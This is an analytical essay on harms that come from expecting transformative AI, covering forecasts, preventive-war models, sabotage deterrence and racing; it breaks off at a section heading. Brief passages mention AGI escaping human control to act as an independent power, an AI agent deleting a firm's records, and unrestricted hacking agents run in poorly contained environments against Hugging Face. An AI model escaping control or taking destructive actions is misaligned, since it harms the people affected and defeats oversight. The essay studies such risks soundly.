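# Harms caused by expecting transformative AI, whether or not it arrives

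## How an expectation can do harm on its own

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers disagree about when it will come, and some doubt it will come at all, yet governments, companies and individuals already make decisions assuming it is near. Some of those decisions do damage that has little to do with what AI can do at the time. An *expectation harm* is damage that would shrink if people expected less from AI while the technology stayed the same.

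Much of the literature uses a related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), for AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. AGI is defined by its abilities rather than its effect on the world, so it could exist for years before becoming transformative if firms were slow to adopt it. A *timeline* is a forecast of when such AI will arrive, ideally a probability distribution over years. A "short" timeline is one in which it arrives within a few years.

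### The test

A harm comes from an expectation, rather than from the technology, if it would shrink when people expected less and the technology stayed the same. If a call-centre worker loses a job to software that answers calls well, the technology caused the harm, because the software would still answer the calls even if everyone had lower hopes for 2030. But if managers dismiss the worker this year because they expect such software next year, the lost job is an expectation harm, since with a lower expectation they would probably have kept the worker on.

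In symbols, let C(e, t) be the cost that people bear when they hold expectation e and the technology turns out as t. The expectation harm is

C(high, t) − C(low, t)

with the same t in both terms. Nothing here requires the high expectation to be mistaken. Nor does a positive difference show that people ought to expect less, because the same expectation may also lead a government to build defences that it will need.

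The test is a thought experiment that lowers expectations while holding the technology fixed. In practice, lower expectations would also slow the technology, because investors fund AI research for the profits they expect. The test separates harm caused by the expectation from harm caused by the technology, but it does not predict what would happen if enthusiasm cooled. Nobody can observe the low-expectation case, so the evidence has to come from the reasons decision-makers give, or from comparing people who face the same technology with different expectations of it.

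### From forecast to cost

An expectation causes harm in several steps. Someone publishes a forecast, other people come to believe some version of it, they make a different decision because of it, and that decision harms them or others. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next.

Many people hear forecasts without believing them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that policy circles often treat talk of AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the large companies pursue it seriously. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) quotes her testimony in a history of such predictions. Other people believe something the forecasters never held. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The forecasters considered that the single most likely year, but their median dates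 were somewhat later. They added a note saying so seven months after publication. By then, anyone who had read the title as a predicted date had been expecting superhuman AI sooner than the forecasters were.

People may also hold a belief without acting on it. They may say that the world will change within three years and keep paying into the same pension. A bet is one way to test whether they mean it. On the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *AI 2027*, a commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. People who refuse such a bet may not be willing to act on their belief, or they may only think the bet is a poor way to do so. The commenter acknowledged that the bet does not work for people who are certain that doom or utopia will follow soon after AGI, since they would have no use for the winnings, but thought that view extreme. The commenter also noted that a bank loan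 might offer better terms.

A decision based on an expectation does little or no harm if people can easily reverse it or would have made it anyway. A student who adds one course on machine learning has lost little if the forecast was wrong. If a company mentions AI when announcing staff cuts that it would have made anyway because of a downturn, its expectations about AI have not harmed anyone.

### When the belief has to be false

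Whether people expect transformative AI and whether it arrives are separate matters, which gives four cases.

| | It arrives | It does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **People expect it** | A state attacks a rival's AI project to stop the rival from growing stronger; people die in the war although the forecast was right | A worker stops saving for a pension and reaches old age poor |
| **People do not expect it** | A government has no defence ready when AI makes expert hacking cheap | An AI agent already in use deletes a firm's records, a harm of the technology alone |

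Giving up a pension in the expectation of wealth from AI harms the saver only if that wealth never reaches them. This can happen even if AI arrives, and if AI made some people rich but left this worker unemployed, the missing savings would hurt more. A war kills people whether or not the AI that the attacker feared ever arrives, though a defender of the attack could still argue that it prevented something worse.

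An expectation can also do harm by being wrong only about timing. Someone who emptied a savings account in 2026 because they expected transformative AI within three years would be almost as badly off if it arrived in 2045 as if it never arrived.

The unprepared government is an example of a *missed warning*, a failure to prepare for an event that does come. Lower expectations would make its position worse. The opposite error is a *false alarm*, harmful action taken for an event that does not come, or does not come when expected. The pension is an example. The war in the table is an expectation harm but not a false alarm, so waiting to see whether the forecasts come true cannot settle how much harm they do.

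### Agreement between people who disagree about AI

Some people who take AGI seriously hold this idea. That makes it more interesting than if only sceptics held it, since they could be using it as another way to say that AI will disappoint. Jim Mitre, who directs work on global and emerging risks at RAND, a US research organisation, put it to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 (Mitre 2025). He drew his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, from a paper of the same name that he had written with a colleague, Joel Predd.

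Four of the five problems concern what AGI might be able to do. It might suddenly yield a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot retaliate in kind. It might shift the balance of power more slowly, as armed forces adopt it at scale. It might help people without expertise make dangerous weapons, or escape human control and act as an independent power. Only the fifth problem, instability, meets the test for an expectation harm. Mitre told the senators that states' perceptions of whether AGI is feasible, and of whether getting it first brings an advantage, "could become as critical as the technology itself". How readily a state acts will depend partly on what it thinks its rivals have and intend, and a misreading could lead to arms build-ups or a first strike.

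Mitre's three-page testimony supports this only by comparison with the Cold War and cites no state that had already acted on a belief about AGI, so the mechanism is plausible but so far no more than that. Under the second problem, Mitre reads the history of military innovation as suggesting that the ability to adopt a technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. If that holds for AGI, a state that tried to be first would be risking war for a lead worth less than it supposed, and the damage would come almost entirely from the belief. Talking expectations down has drawbacks too, however. In a talk that NSI (2025), a US analysis firm, summarised under the same title, Mitre stressed that progress on one of the five problems could aggravate another, and a government that expects little of AGI will presumably prepare little for the other four.

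In an interview for the podcast The Trajectory, Predd advised leaders to treat AGI as technically credible but deeply uncertain, and to assume that it will be transformational if it arrives. The computer scientist Cal Newport, by contrast, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build AI far beyond human ability, that it may be impossible, and that the leading companies are many innovations away from it. Even so, he argues, people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do in the process.

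Newport's example is a set of attacks in the summer of 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Newport, OpenAI took ordinary software agents that run on a language model, removed restrictions, added dangerous features and ran many of them in poorly contained environments. The company wanted to do well on a hacking test that it regarded as a milestone toward superintelligence.

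How far expectation caused this harm depends on OpenAI's motive. Newport concedes that the company was interested in selling shares to the public, and that a strong score might have served that purpose too. A firm with modest expectations might have run the same experiment before a share sale. Newport still favors belief as the explanation, citing conversations with people connected to the companies, which readers cannot check. The harm also required agents good enough to break in, so it was partly due to the technology whatever the motive.

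Newport's essay dismisses the idea that AI will speed up its own development as an old Silicon Valley trope. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This is hard to reconcile with calling self-improvement a rhetorical crutch, though it does not show that superintelligence is close. Newport's argument about recklessness holds even if this premise is wrong, because it depends only on people holding the belief and acting on it.

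*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) presents a more academic version of this argument. It argues that visions of salvation and of catastrophe both make AGI look urgent and unavoidable, and so redirect attention and resources whether or not AGI is feasible. The paper mostly interprets what people in the industry say and doesn't measure how much is redirected. It also raises the separate question of who gains from high expectations.

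### What people expected in late 2026

Expectations differed by decades, partly because people were answering different questions. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which gave dates for two milestones. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports answers that a panel gave in April and May. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,334 Anthropic staff with 10,980 US adults, all surveyed by Anthropic in August.

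| Who answered | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | AI researchers so good that a company would sooner keep them than the best human team | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| The same | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panellists agree that AGI exists: on sale, better than 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of their tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median year 2050 |
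| Superforecasters on the panel | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median year 2047 |
| US adults (Sacher and colleagues) | AI technically able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% say yes |
| Anthropic staff | The same | 91% say yes |

The difference in milestones explains only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project expects AI to beat top experts at virtually everything some two decades before the panel expects it to beat the 90th percentile, which is a lower bar. The panel's conditions on price, sale and majority agreement could account for a few years. Its median year also applies only if AGI comes this century. Multiplying by the chance that it does gives the median expert roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039, though medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.

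Some of the remaining difference is due to timing. Lifland and colleagues relied most on METR's estimate, which appeared half a year after the panel had answered. They derived from it a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, less than three months old, had given that result less than a 4% chance. They published in haste and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors. Meanwhile, the panel's short-range forecasts were looking cautious. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated this figure at 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

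People still disagreed after seeing new evidence. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, read the same estimate and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people now treated superintelligence in that year as the baseline. The median forecast doesn't represent the whole expert panel either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

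Forecasts also change faster than the decisions based on them. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought one median forecast forward from late 2029 to mid 2028. That forecast was for the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A student halfway through a degree cannot change degrees as often as a forecaster can revise a date, which may be every quarter.

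Anthropic's survey comes closest to measuring beliefs that ordinary people might act on. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, compared with only 5% of US workers. So although a good many adults expect AI to be capable of Nobel-level science, few expect it to be able to do most of their own job. People with that combination of beliefs have little reason to change careers. The comparison is imperfect because Sacher and colleagues drew the adults from an opt-in online panel and excluded those who answered "don't know", an option the staff did not have. In both groups, though, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

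The effects of an expectation depend on what people think AI will bring, as well as when. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported an October survey of more than 7,300 US adults, who on the whole expected AI to enlarge the economy without adding jobs. Even if they expect AI at the same time, someone who foresees a boom without jobs may well save more, while someone who foresees plenty for all may stop saving.

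These surveys measured how widely people expect transformative AI but did not record what respondents then did, so they leave open how much harm the expectation causes. The public's answers are most relevant to decisions each person makes alone, such as those about pensions and degrees. Very few people decide whether to start a war or how to run a hazardous experiment, and they are almost unaffected by when the median adult expects transformative AI.

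## Preventive attack: how an expected shift in power can lead to war

A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas it makes a preemptive attack because it thinks the rival is about to strike. A preventive attack rests on a forecast, because the rival does not yet have the strength that the attacker fears and may never get it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have fought preventive wars before, and analysts now ask whether the approach of AGI could lead them to do so again. No state has openly attacked another's AI programme to hold back AGI, so the evidence comes from models, exercises and comparisons with earlier weapons.

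### Why a bargain can fail

Because war destroys lives and wealth, two states that can both foresee roughly how a war would end should prefer to divide whatever they are disputing along those lines without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to do this. One of his answers was the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would avoid war fails because a rising power cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Even if the rising power is sincere when it offers to leave its neighbour alone, it will gain by breaking the promise once it is stronger, and no authority above the two states can hold it to its word. The neighbour can foresee this and may decide to fight while its chances are still good.

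An expected shift in power can lead to war even when neither side has misjudged the other. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of conflict to a shift in power that is large and fast compared with what the two sides would save by not fighting. The rising state can keep the peace during a slow shift by making modest concessions each year, but if power shifts all at once, nothing it can hand over beforehand will be enough to prevent war. Many people who expect AGI soon also expect it to change the balance of power suddenly.

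### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war keeps the prize from then on. The declining state would have a 0.8 chance of winning a war now. In the second period, its chance would still be 0.8 if its rival had failed to get AGI, but only 0.2 if the rival had succeeded. War would do damage worth 0.2 to the declining state if fought now, or 0.1 if fought later. Let b be the probability the declining state assigns to its rival getting AGI.

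Fighting now gives it an 80% chance of both prizes, less the cost of the war:

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4

If it keeps the peace, the rival can give up at most the whole of the first prize, worth 1. In the second period the rival will give up only enough to prevent a war, which is what the declining state could expect to gain by fighting at that point. That is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 if the rival has no AGI and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 if it has. Peace is therefore worth at most

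1 + 0.7(1 − b) + 0.1b = 1.7 − 0.6b

War pays when 1.4 is greater than 1.7 − 0.6b, which happens once b exceeds one half.

| Belief that the rival will get AGI (b) | Most that peace can offer | War now, at a cost of 0.2 | War now, at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 1.55 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 0.60 |

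When b is 0.75, even the best peaceful deal is worth 0.15 less to the declining state than war. A rival that got AGI would keep 0.9 of the second period's prize and could easily give up the missing 0.15. It might promise to do so, but when the second period came it would have no reason to keep that promise, and the declining state knows this in advance.

The condition for war does not depend on whether the rival will actually get AGI. If the rival was never going to get it, peace could have brought the attacker as much as 1.7, so the attacker lost up to 0.3 by going to war. If the rival was going to get it, peace could have brought at most 1.1, so the attacker gained at least 0.3 by going to war. In both cases the war is an expectation harm, because it would not have happened if b had been 0.4 instead of 0.6.

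Nuclear weapons might raise the cost of war now from 0.2 to 1. A state would then get only 0.6 from fighting, but could get as much as 1.1 from peace, even if it was certain its rival would get AGI. The rival could keep the peace by giving up half of the first prize. If the other numbers stay the same, any cost above 0.5 rules out war, however likely the state thinks its rival is to get AGI.

The example gives a state only two choices, war or peace, but a state can also try to slow its rival down. Suppose b is 0.4, too low for war to be worthwhile, and a cyberattack would cut it to 0.2. That would raise the most that peace can offer from 1.46 to 1.58, so the cyberattack is worthwhile if its downsides add up to less than 0.12. Even if it might set off a nuclear war (worth 0.6 to the state), the cyberattack would be worthwhile as long as the chance of that was below about 12% and it had no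 other downside. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a government that would never choose a war over AGI might knowingly risk one.

### Whether AGI could undo nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons keep the expected damage from war high only if they still threaten a state that has AGI. Fearon thinks they would. He wrote a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The chapter considers the first two problems that Mitre presented to the Senate, a sudden wonder weapon and a broad shift in the balance of power. Fearon finds neither likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or an attack.

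Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, decided by strength and skill, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. So even a country made far richer by AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

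To escape this, a state with AGI would have to destroy its rival's weapons in a single strike or stop nearly everything the rival launched. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. That would involve thousands of steps, any of which could go wrong, and nobody can test the whole operation beforehand. The rival can add decoys, choose its movements at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Missile defence can also be countered, because missiles are only one way to deliver a bomb. A state that feared losing its deterrent could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

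Fearon grants that AI able to control the minds of leaders or whole populations would be an exception to his argument, but he considers it fanciful. His argument concerns the limits of what AGI could do, so it does not depend much on when AGI arrives. But he thinks shorter timelines could be more destabilising because they raise the risk of a panicked response.

Even so, Fearon's chapter does not rule out every route to war. AGI might improve a state's chances in a first strike without making success likely, and the rival would then hurry to rebuild its deterrent, which could itself be dangerous. Fearon expects few leaders to plan a first strike. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* agrees, and adds that such fears could make states quick to attack even if the fears were unjustified.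 Fearon's argument is also less reassuring about sabotage, because it mainly concerns conquest.

### What leaders would have to believe

The most direct study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash. They worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that conclusion.

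Their framework has four variables, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*). The first is the expected shift in the balance of power, including its size and speed. In the worked example, this is the fall from 0.8 to 0.2, together with the belief b that it will happen. The second and third are how well an attack would work and how much it would cost. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either through war or through the rival's excessive demands once it is stronger.

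The example fixed the fourth variable by assuming that the rival would concede only what it had to. Suppose instead that the declining state trusted a rival with AGI to leave it half of the second prize. Peace could then be worth at least 1.5 to it at any level of belief, and war would never leave it better off. Two governments with the same beliefs about the technology could therefore differ over whether to attack, because one trusts its rival and the other doesn't.

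Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is more likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and most likely when they also expect rapid change and a durable *first-mover advantage*, meaning a gain for whoever develops or adopts the technology first. Clark infers that future conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled". This gives too much weight to one variable. Even a leader who fully believed in AGI would have reason to attack only if the attack would work, the expected losses were acceptable, and the rival could not be trusted.

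They also judge that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The worked example suggests why. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works, and its new capabilities may make an attack easier or more effective. A state that is behind must act on a forecast, against a rival that may be about to become much stronger and can already retaliate. If this is right, the more likely attack would come after AGI exists, and would still depend on expectations about how soon others will catch up and how much the monopoly is worth.

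A RAND exercise offers weak evidence that beliefs of this kind change what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on sessions in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to a supposed AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants responded to the same scenario with different expectations of the technology, which is close to the comparison that would reveal an expectation harm. But they brought their own beliefs with them, so the more hawkish ones may have been readier to see an advantage, and advice given in an exercise has no real consequences.

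Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that deterrence and stability depend less on the actual rate of progress toward AGI than on what decision-makers believe about it. Outsiders will find progress hard to measure, and leaders can only act on what they think is happening. He cites Japan in 1941, whose government went into a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel similarly. He therefore advises a country in the lead not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that the US government has little control over this, because companies that want investment have strong reasons to oversell.

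Mueller's argument does not imply that war is likely. Expecting a shift in power gives a state a motive to attack, but war follows only if deterrence fails, and he points out that it usually succeeds. China might also see no reason to attack. It could let American companies make the breakthroughs, then copy them and rely on putting the technology to use faster. Its leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

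Uncertainty about what AGI will do could make a preventive attack more or less likely. Another RAND paper, whose abstract an Argentine defence university reprinted under the title *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, suggests that this uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong. It might equally deter leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and date are unclear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that policymakers are likely to dismiss the danger as science fiction. That could lead them to underestimate the risk of AI escaping human control, but it might also make preventive war less likely.

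The beliefs that can lead a state to attack preventively also drive states to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that the case for a US race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions hold, China has a strong reason to use force before the United States wins. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Both sides would be better off if they held back, but holding back makes sense for each only if it is confident that the other is doing the same.

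### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

In 2025 AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. They called the idea *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state tried aggressively to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first by hacking and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. They presented this both as how great powers will behave by default and as an arrangement that governments should try to make more stable.

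Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives a personal probability for each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state that might attack:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
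- If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that the arrangement will work as described. The same figures imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which makes that outcome about two-thirds as likely as the threat working. These products are rough guides at best, because Delaney treats the claims as roughly independent but also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

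The first claim depends on what China's leaders come to believe. Delaney expects them to watch American AI closely and thinks American companies are unlikely to keep their progress secret. But influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Even good spies could report only what the Americans had built, and China's leaders would still have to predict how it would affect the balance of power.

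The second claim depends largely on what sort of attack China would choose. Delaney's list runs from cyberattacks through covert sabotage, assassinations of leading researchers and missile strikes to the use of nuclear weapons, with the more severe attacks being much less likely. States already hack each other routinely, but a missile strike on another great power's civilian data centres would have no recent precedent. Delaney sees an advantage in starting small, since China could show how serious it was and leave time to negotiate. However, the attacks that China could most believably threaten are also the ones that would do the least damage.

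A more basic difficulty is deciding when to act. A nuclear strike is a single, recognisable event, but AI improves gradually, and a government could expand its computing power a little at a time without ever giving its rival an obvious reason to attack. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably send more of them if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so. The comparison is limited, however, because a pilot can turn back at once, while a government that has spent hundreds of billions on data centres may not know which of them its rival objects to.

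The commitment problem explains why the United States cannot reassure China just by making promises. It could promise never to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government, but Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once it had superintelligence. The United States could instead build the promise into the AI, so that the system refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks any attempt to build a successor without that rule. If this worked, states could make the kind of binding commitment that Fearon's theory assumes they cannot. But the United States might not want to bind itself this way, and China would need some way to verify that the AI had the rule.

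*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary by three RAND researchers, assessed the plan soon after it was published. Mueller's later chapter cites the commentary for a weakness in threats to retaliate in kind. A state that is losing the race may be happy to see both sides' AI projects destroyed, because the leader would lose more. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse than damage to the attacker's own AI, but more severe threats are harder to believe. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, which is easy after a missile strike but may be impossible after quiet sabotage.

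*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that great powers rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. The two approaches sometimes call for opposite policies. According to Delaney, someone who wanted sabotage to remain possible might put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and deliberately leave them less than fully defended against hackers. They might also try to make Chinese leaders more worried about a race to superintelligence. Someone who wanted to avoid attacks altogether would protect the data centres and try to reassure those leaders. The main disagreement is about whether a rival's fear is more likely to slow AI development or to start a war. Better ways of checking what other states are building would help under either approach.

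Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, allows for force in a narrower set of cases. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he proposes that countries agree on safety and security standards and enforce them with penalties such as tariffs and limits on advanced chips. Military action by a coalition would be a last resort against an AI system that posed a clear and imminent threat. Brundage distinguishes this from attacking a rival that is merely getting ahead, because the rival would first have broken a known rule. A state could therefore avoid being attacked by following the rules. However, the proposal depends on an agreement that the United States and China have not yet reached, and each might still use the rules as a pretext against the other.

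### A plan to consider strikes on China

*Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers an attack in the other direction, by the United States on China. It examines what the two governments would do if AGI were imminent or already existed. It recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. It also advises the US government to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and to open diplomatic channels with China about AI.

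Newspapers and websites described something more drastic. Wilkins (2026), an article about Stokes, is headlined *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, although its subheading mentions only drills. A machine-written entry in an OECD database of AI incidents goes further with its title, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*.

These accounts had some basis. Stokes lists diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military force as possible responses, including strikes on data centres before China has AGI, according to 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language news article that draws on the *South China Morning Post*. At an online event, Stokes said that US agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such strikes. But a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration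 Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes the report as calling them the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. Stokes included strikes among the options to plan for but did not recommend carrying them out.

The arms analyst William Hartung objected that a strike would risk war between two nuclear powers, and that it would be extremely reckless to bomb data centres over what China might or might not do with them. This is the strongest objection to any preventive attack, and it is especially strong here because much of CNAS's own analysis weakens the case for one. The think tank says that building AGI first would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail. It also finds that China's AI community is not focused on AGI the way Silicon Valley is, at least not yet.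 If so, an American leader who attacked to prevent a decisive Chinese lead could be wrong about the size of the lead and about whether China was seeking it.

One defence of the exercise is that a government that has never considered the question might decide badly in a hurry. Officials who worked through a strike and its consequences could well become less keen on one. But Chinese officials can read such reports too. 华侨网 ended its article by saying that open discussion of strikes poisons the atmosphere, and a Chinese official who read only the headlines would have more reason to think conflict inevitable, which is the fourth of Burdette and Demelash's variables. Data centres are also no longer unthinkable targets, since Iran bombed some of Amazon's in Bahrain and the Emirates during its conflict with the United States in March 2026.

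### Faster progress or harder targets

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who wrote another chapter in the RAND collection, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when no government can tell how close its rivals are. Countries can count missiles, but outsiders find it hard to assess the data, private code and computing clusters behind progress in AI. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar doubts about each other between 1945 and 1962 and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster route to AGI, if rivals could observe it, would shorten this period. Kreps adds that AGI itself might then help governments foresee how an adversary would react to a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid wars that begin with a misjudgment.

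Her argument works best where the fear is false. In the worked example, a state that wrongly put b at 0.7 would call off its attack if it could see that its rival was making no progress. But if the rival really was about to succeed, the same openness would push b toward 1 and make war more attractive. The commitment problem exists even when a state knows exactly what its rival is building, so openness cannot solve it. Openness could still help if it also showed what the rival intended to do with AGI, but code and computing power reveal little about intentions.

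Kreps also assumes that rivals will let each other see a moderate amount of their work, such as test results and the scale of training, but admits that a state with a temporary lead may prefer secrecy. She wrote assuming that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Many forecasts from late 2026 put it much sooner, so the period she worries about may already be shrinking, whether or not governments can see more of each other's work. Brundage, in the same collection, considers speed itself a danger because companies and countries are tempted to cut corners on safety when they move fast.

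Other RAND researchers would try to make attacks less useful, whatever the pace of progress. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few buildings. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) develops this into a broader plan based on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and build defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries developed. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the race takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible. It does not try to win the race or slow it down.

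In the worked example, resilience makes sabotage less effective. If an attack that would have cut b from 0.4 to 0.2 could now cut it only to 0.35, its value to the attacker would fall from 0.12 to 0.03. Rideout would also weaken the motive to attack if a country that felt able to survive its rival's AGI no longer thought that losing the race meant losing everything. Both effects hold even if AGI arrives late or never, an advantage over a plan that depends on guessing the date.

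Protection has drawbacks, however. Mueller notes in his 2025 chapter that a country must pay for most of it in advance, and that an attacker can pick whichever weak points remain. Private companies own most of the American AI industry and may resist anything that makes it less efficient. A well-protected project could also frighten rivals more, because they would know they could no longer stop it. Mueller accepts that a state cannot make itself as safe as possible and also stay vulnerable enough to reassure others. He still thinks that most protective measures threaten nobody, since a stronger wall around a data centre gives its owner little extra power to attack.

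### Individuals who reason the same way

An individual can make the same calculation as a state. Someone who believes that a company is about to build a machine that will kill everyone may conclude that almost anything is justified to stop it. Fearon writes in Kreps and colleagues that if people are free to assume AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational response is to try to destroy all work on it at once, by force if necessary. He offers this as a reason to limit what people assume AGI can do, since they can't discuss policy sensibly otherwise.

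A person who rejected those limits would still have to show that violence would work. A state that wins the war in the example controls the prize from then on, but someone who attacked a researcher or set fire to an office would leave the rest of the company and its competitors at home and abroad still working. The chance that someone builds AGI would barely change, so there would be almost no benefit to weigh against the injury or death. The attack might even backfire if companies became more secretive or the public came to associate concern about AI with violence.

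The threat of punishment may also deter an individual less than a government. Leaders who think about attacking another country have cities, armies and their own positions to lose. A person who is sure that everyone will soon die has little reason to fear prison. Violence of this kind is an expectation harm only if the belief about AI motivated the attacker, since a burglar or someone with a personal grudge might choose the same target.

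Mueller includes AI researchers and investors among the possible targets of a state's preventive attack, and assassination among the means. He also extends his framework to attackers who are not states. If a prominent researcher were killed, a government that already feared a preventive attack might suspect its rival before the police could establish whether the killer had acted alone.

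## Racing: how urgency weakens safety and security

A government or company that fears a rival will get transformative AI first may skip precautions to save time. A developer might release a model after a week of testing instead of three months, or put off securing its code against hackers. This can cause harm even if transformative AI never arrives, since a poorly tested system can fail as soon as someone uses it. If the AI turns out to be as powerful as people expected, the harm will be greater.

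### Trading safety for speed

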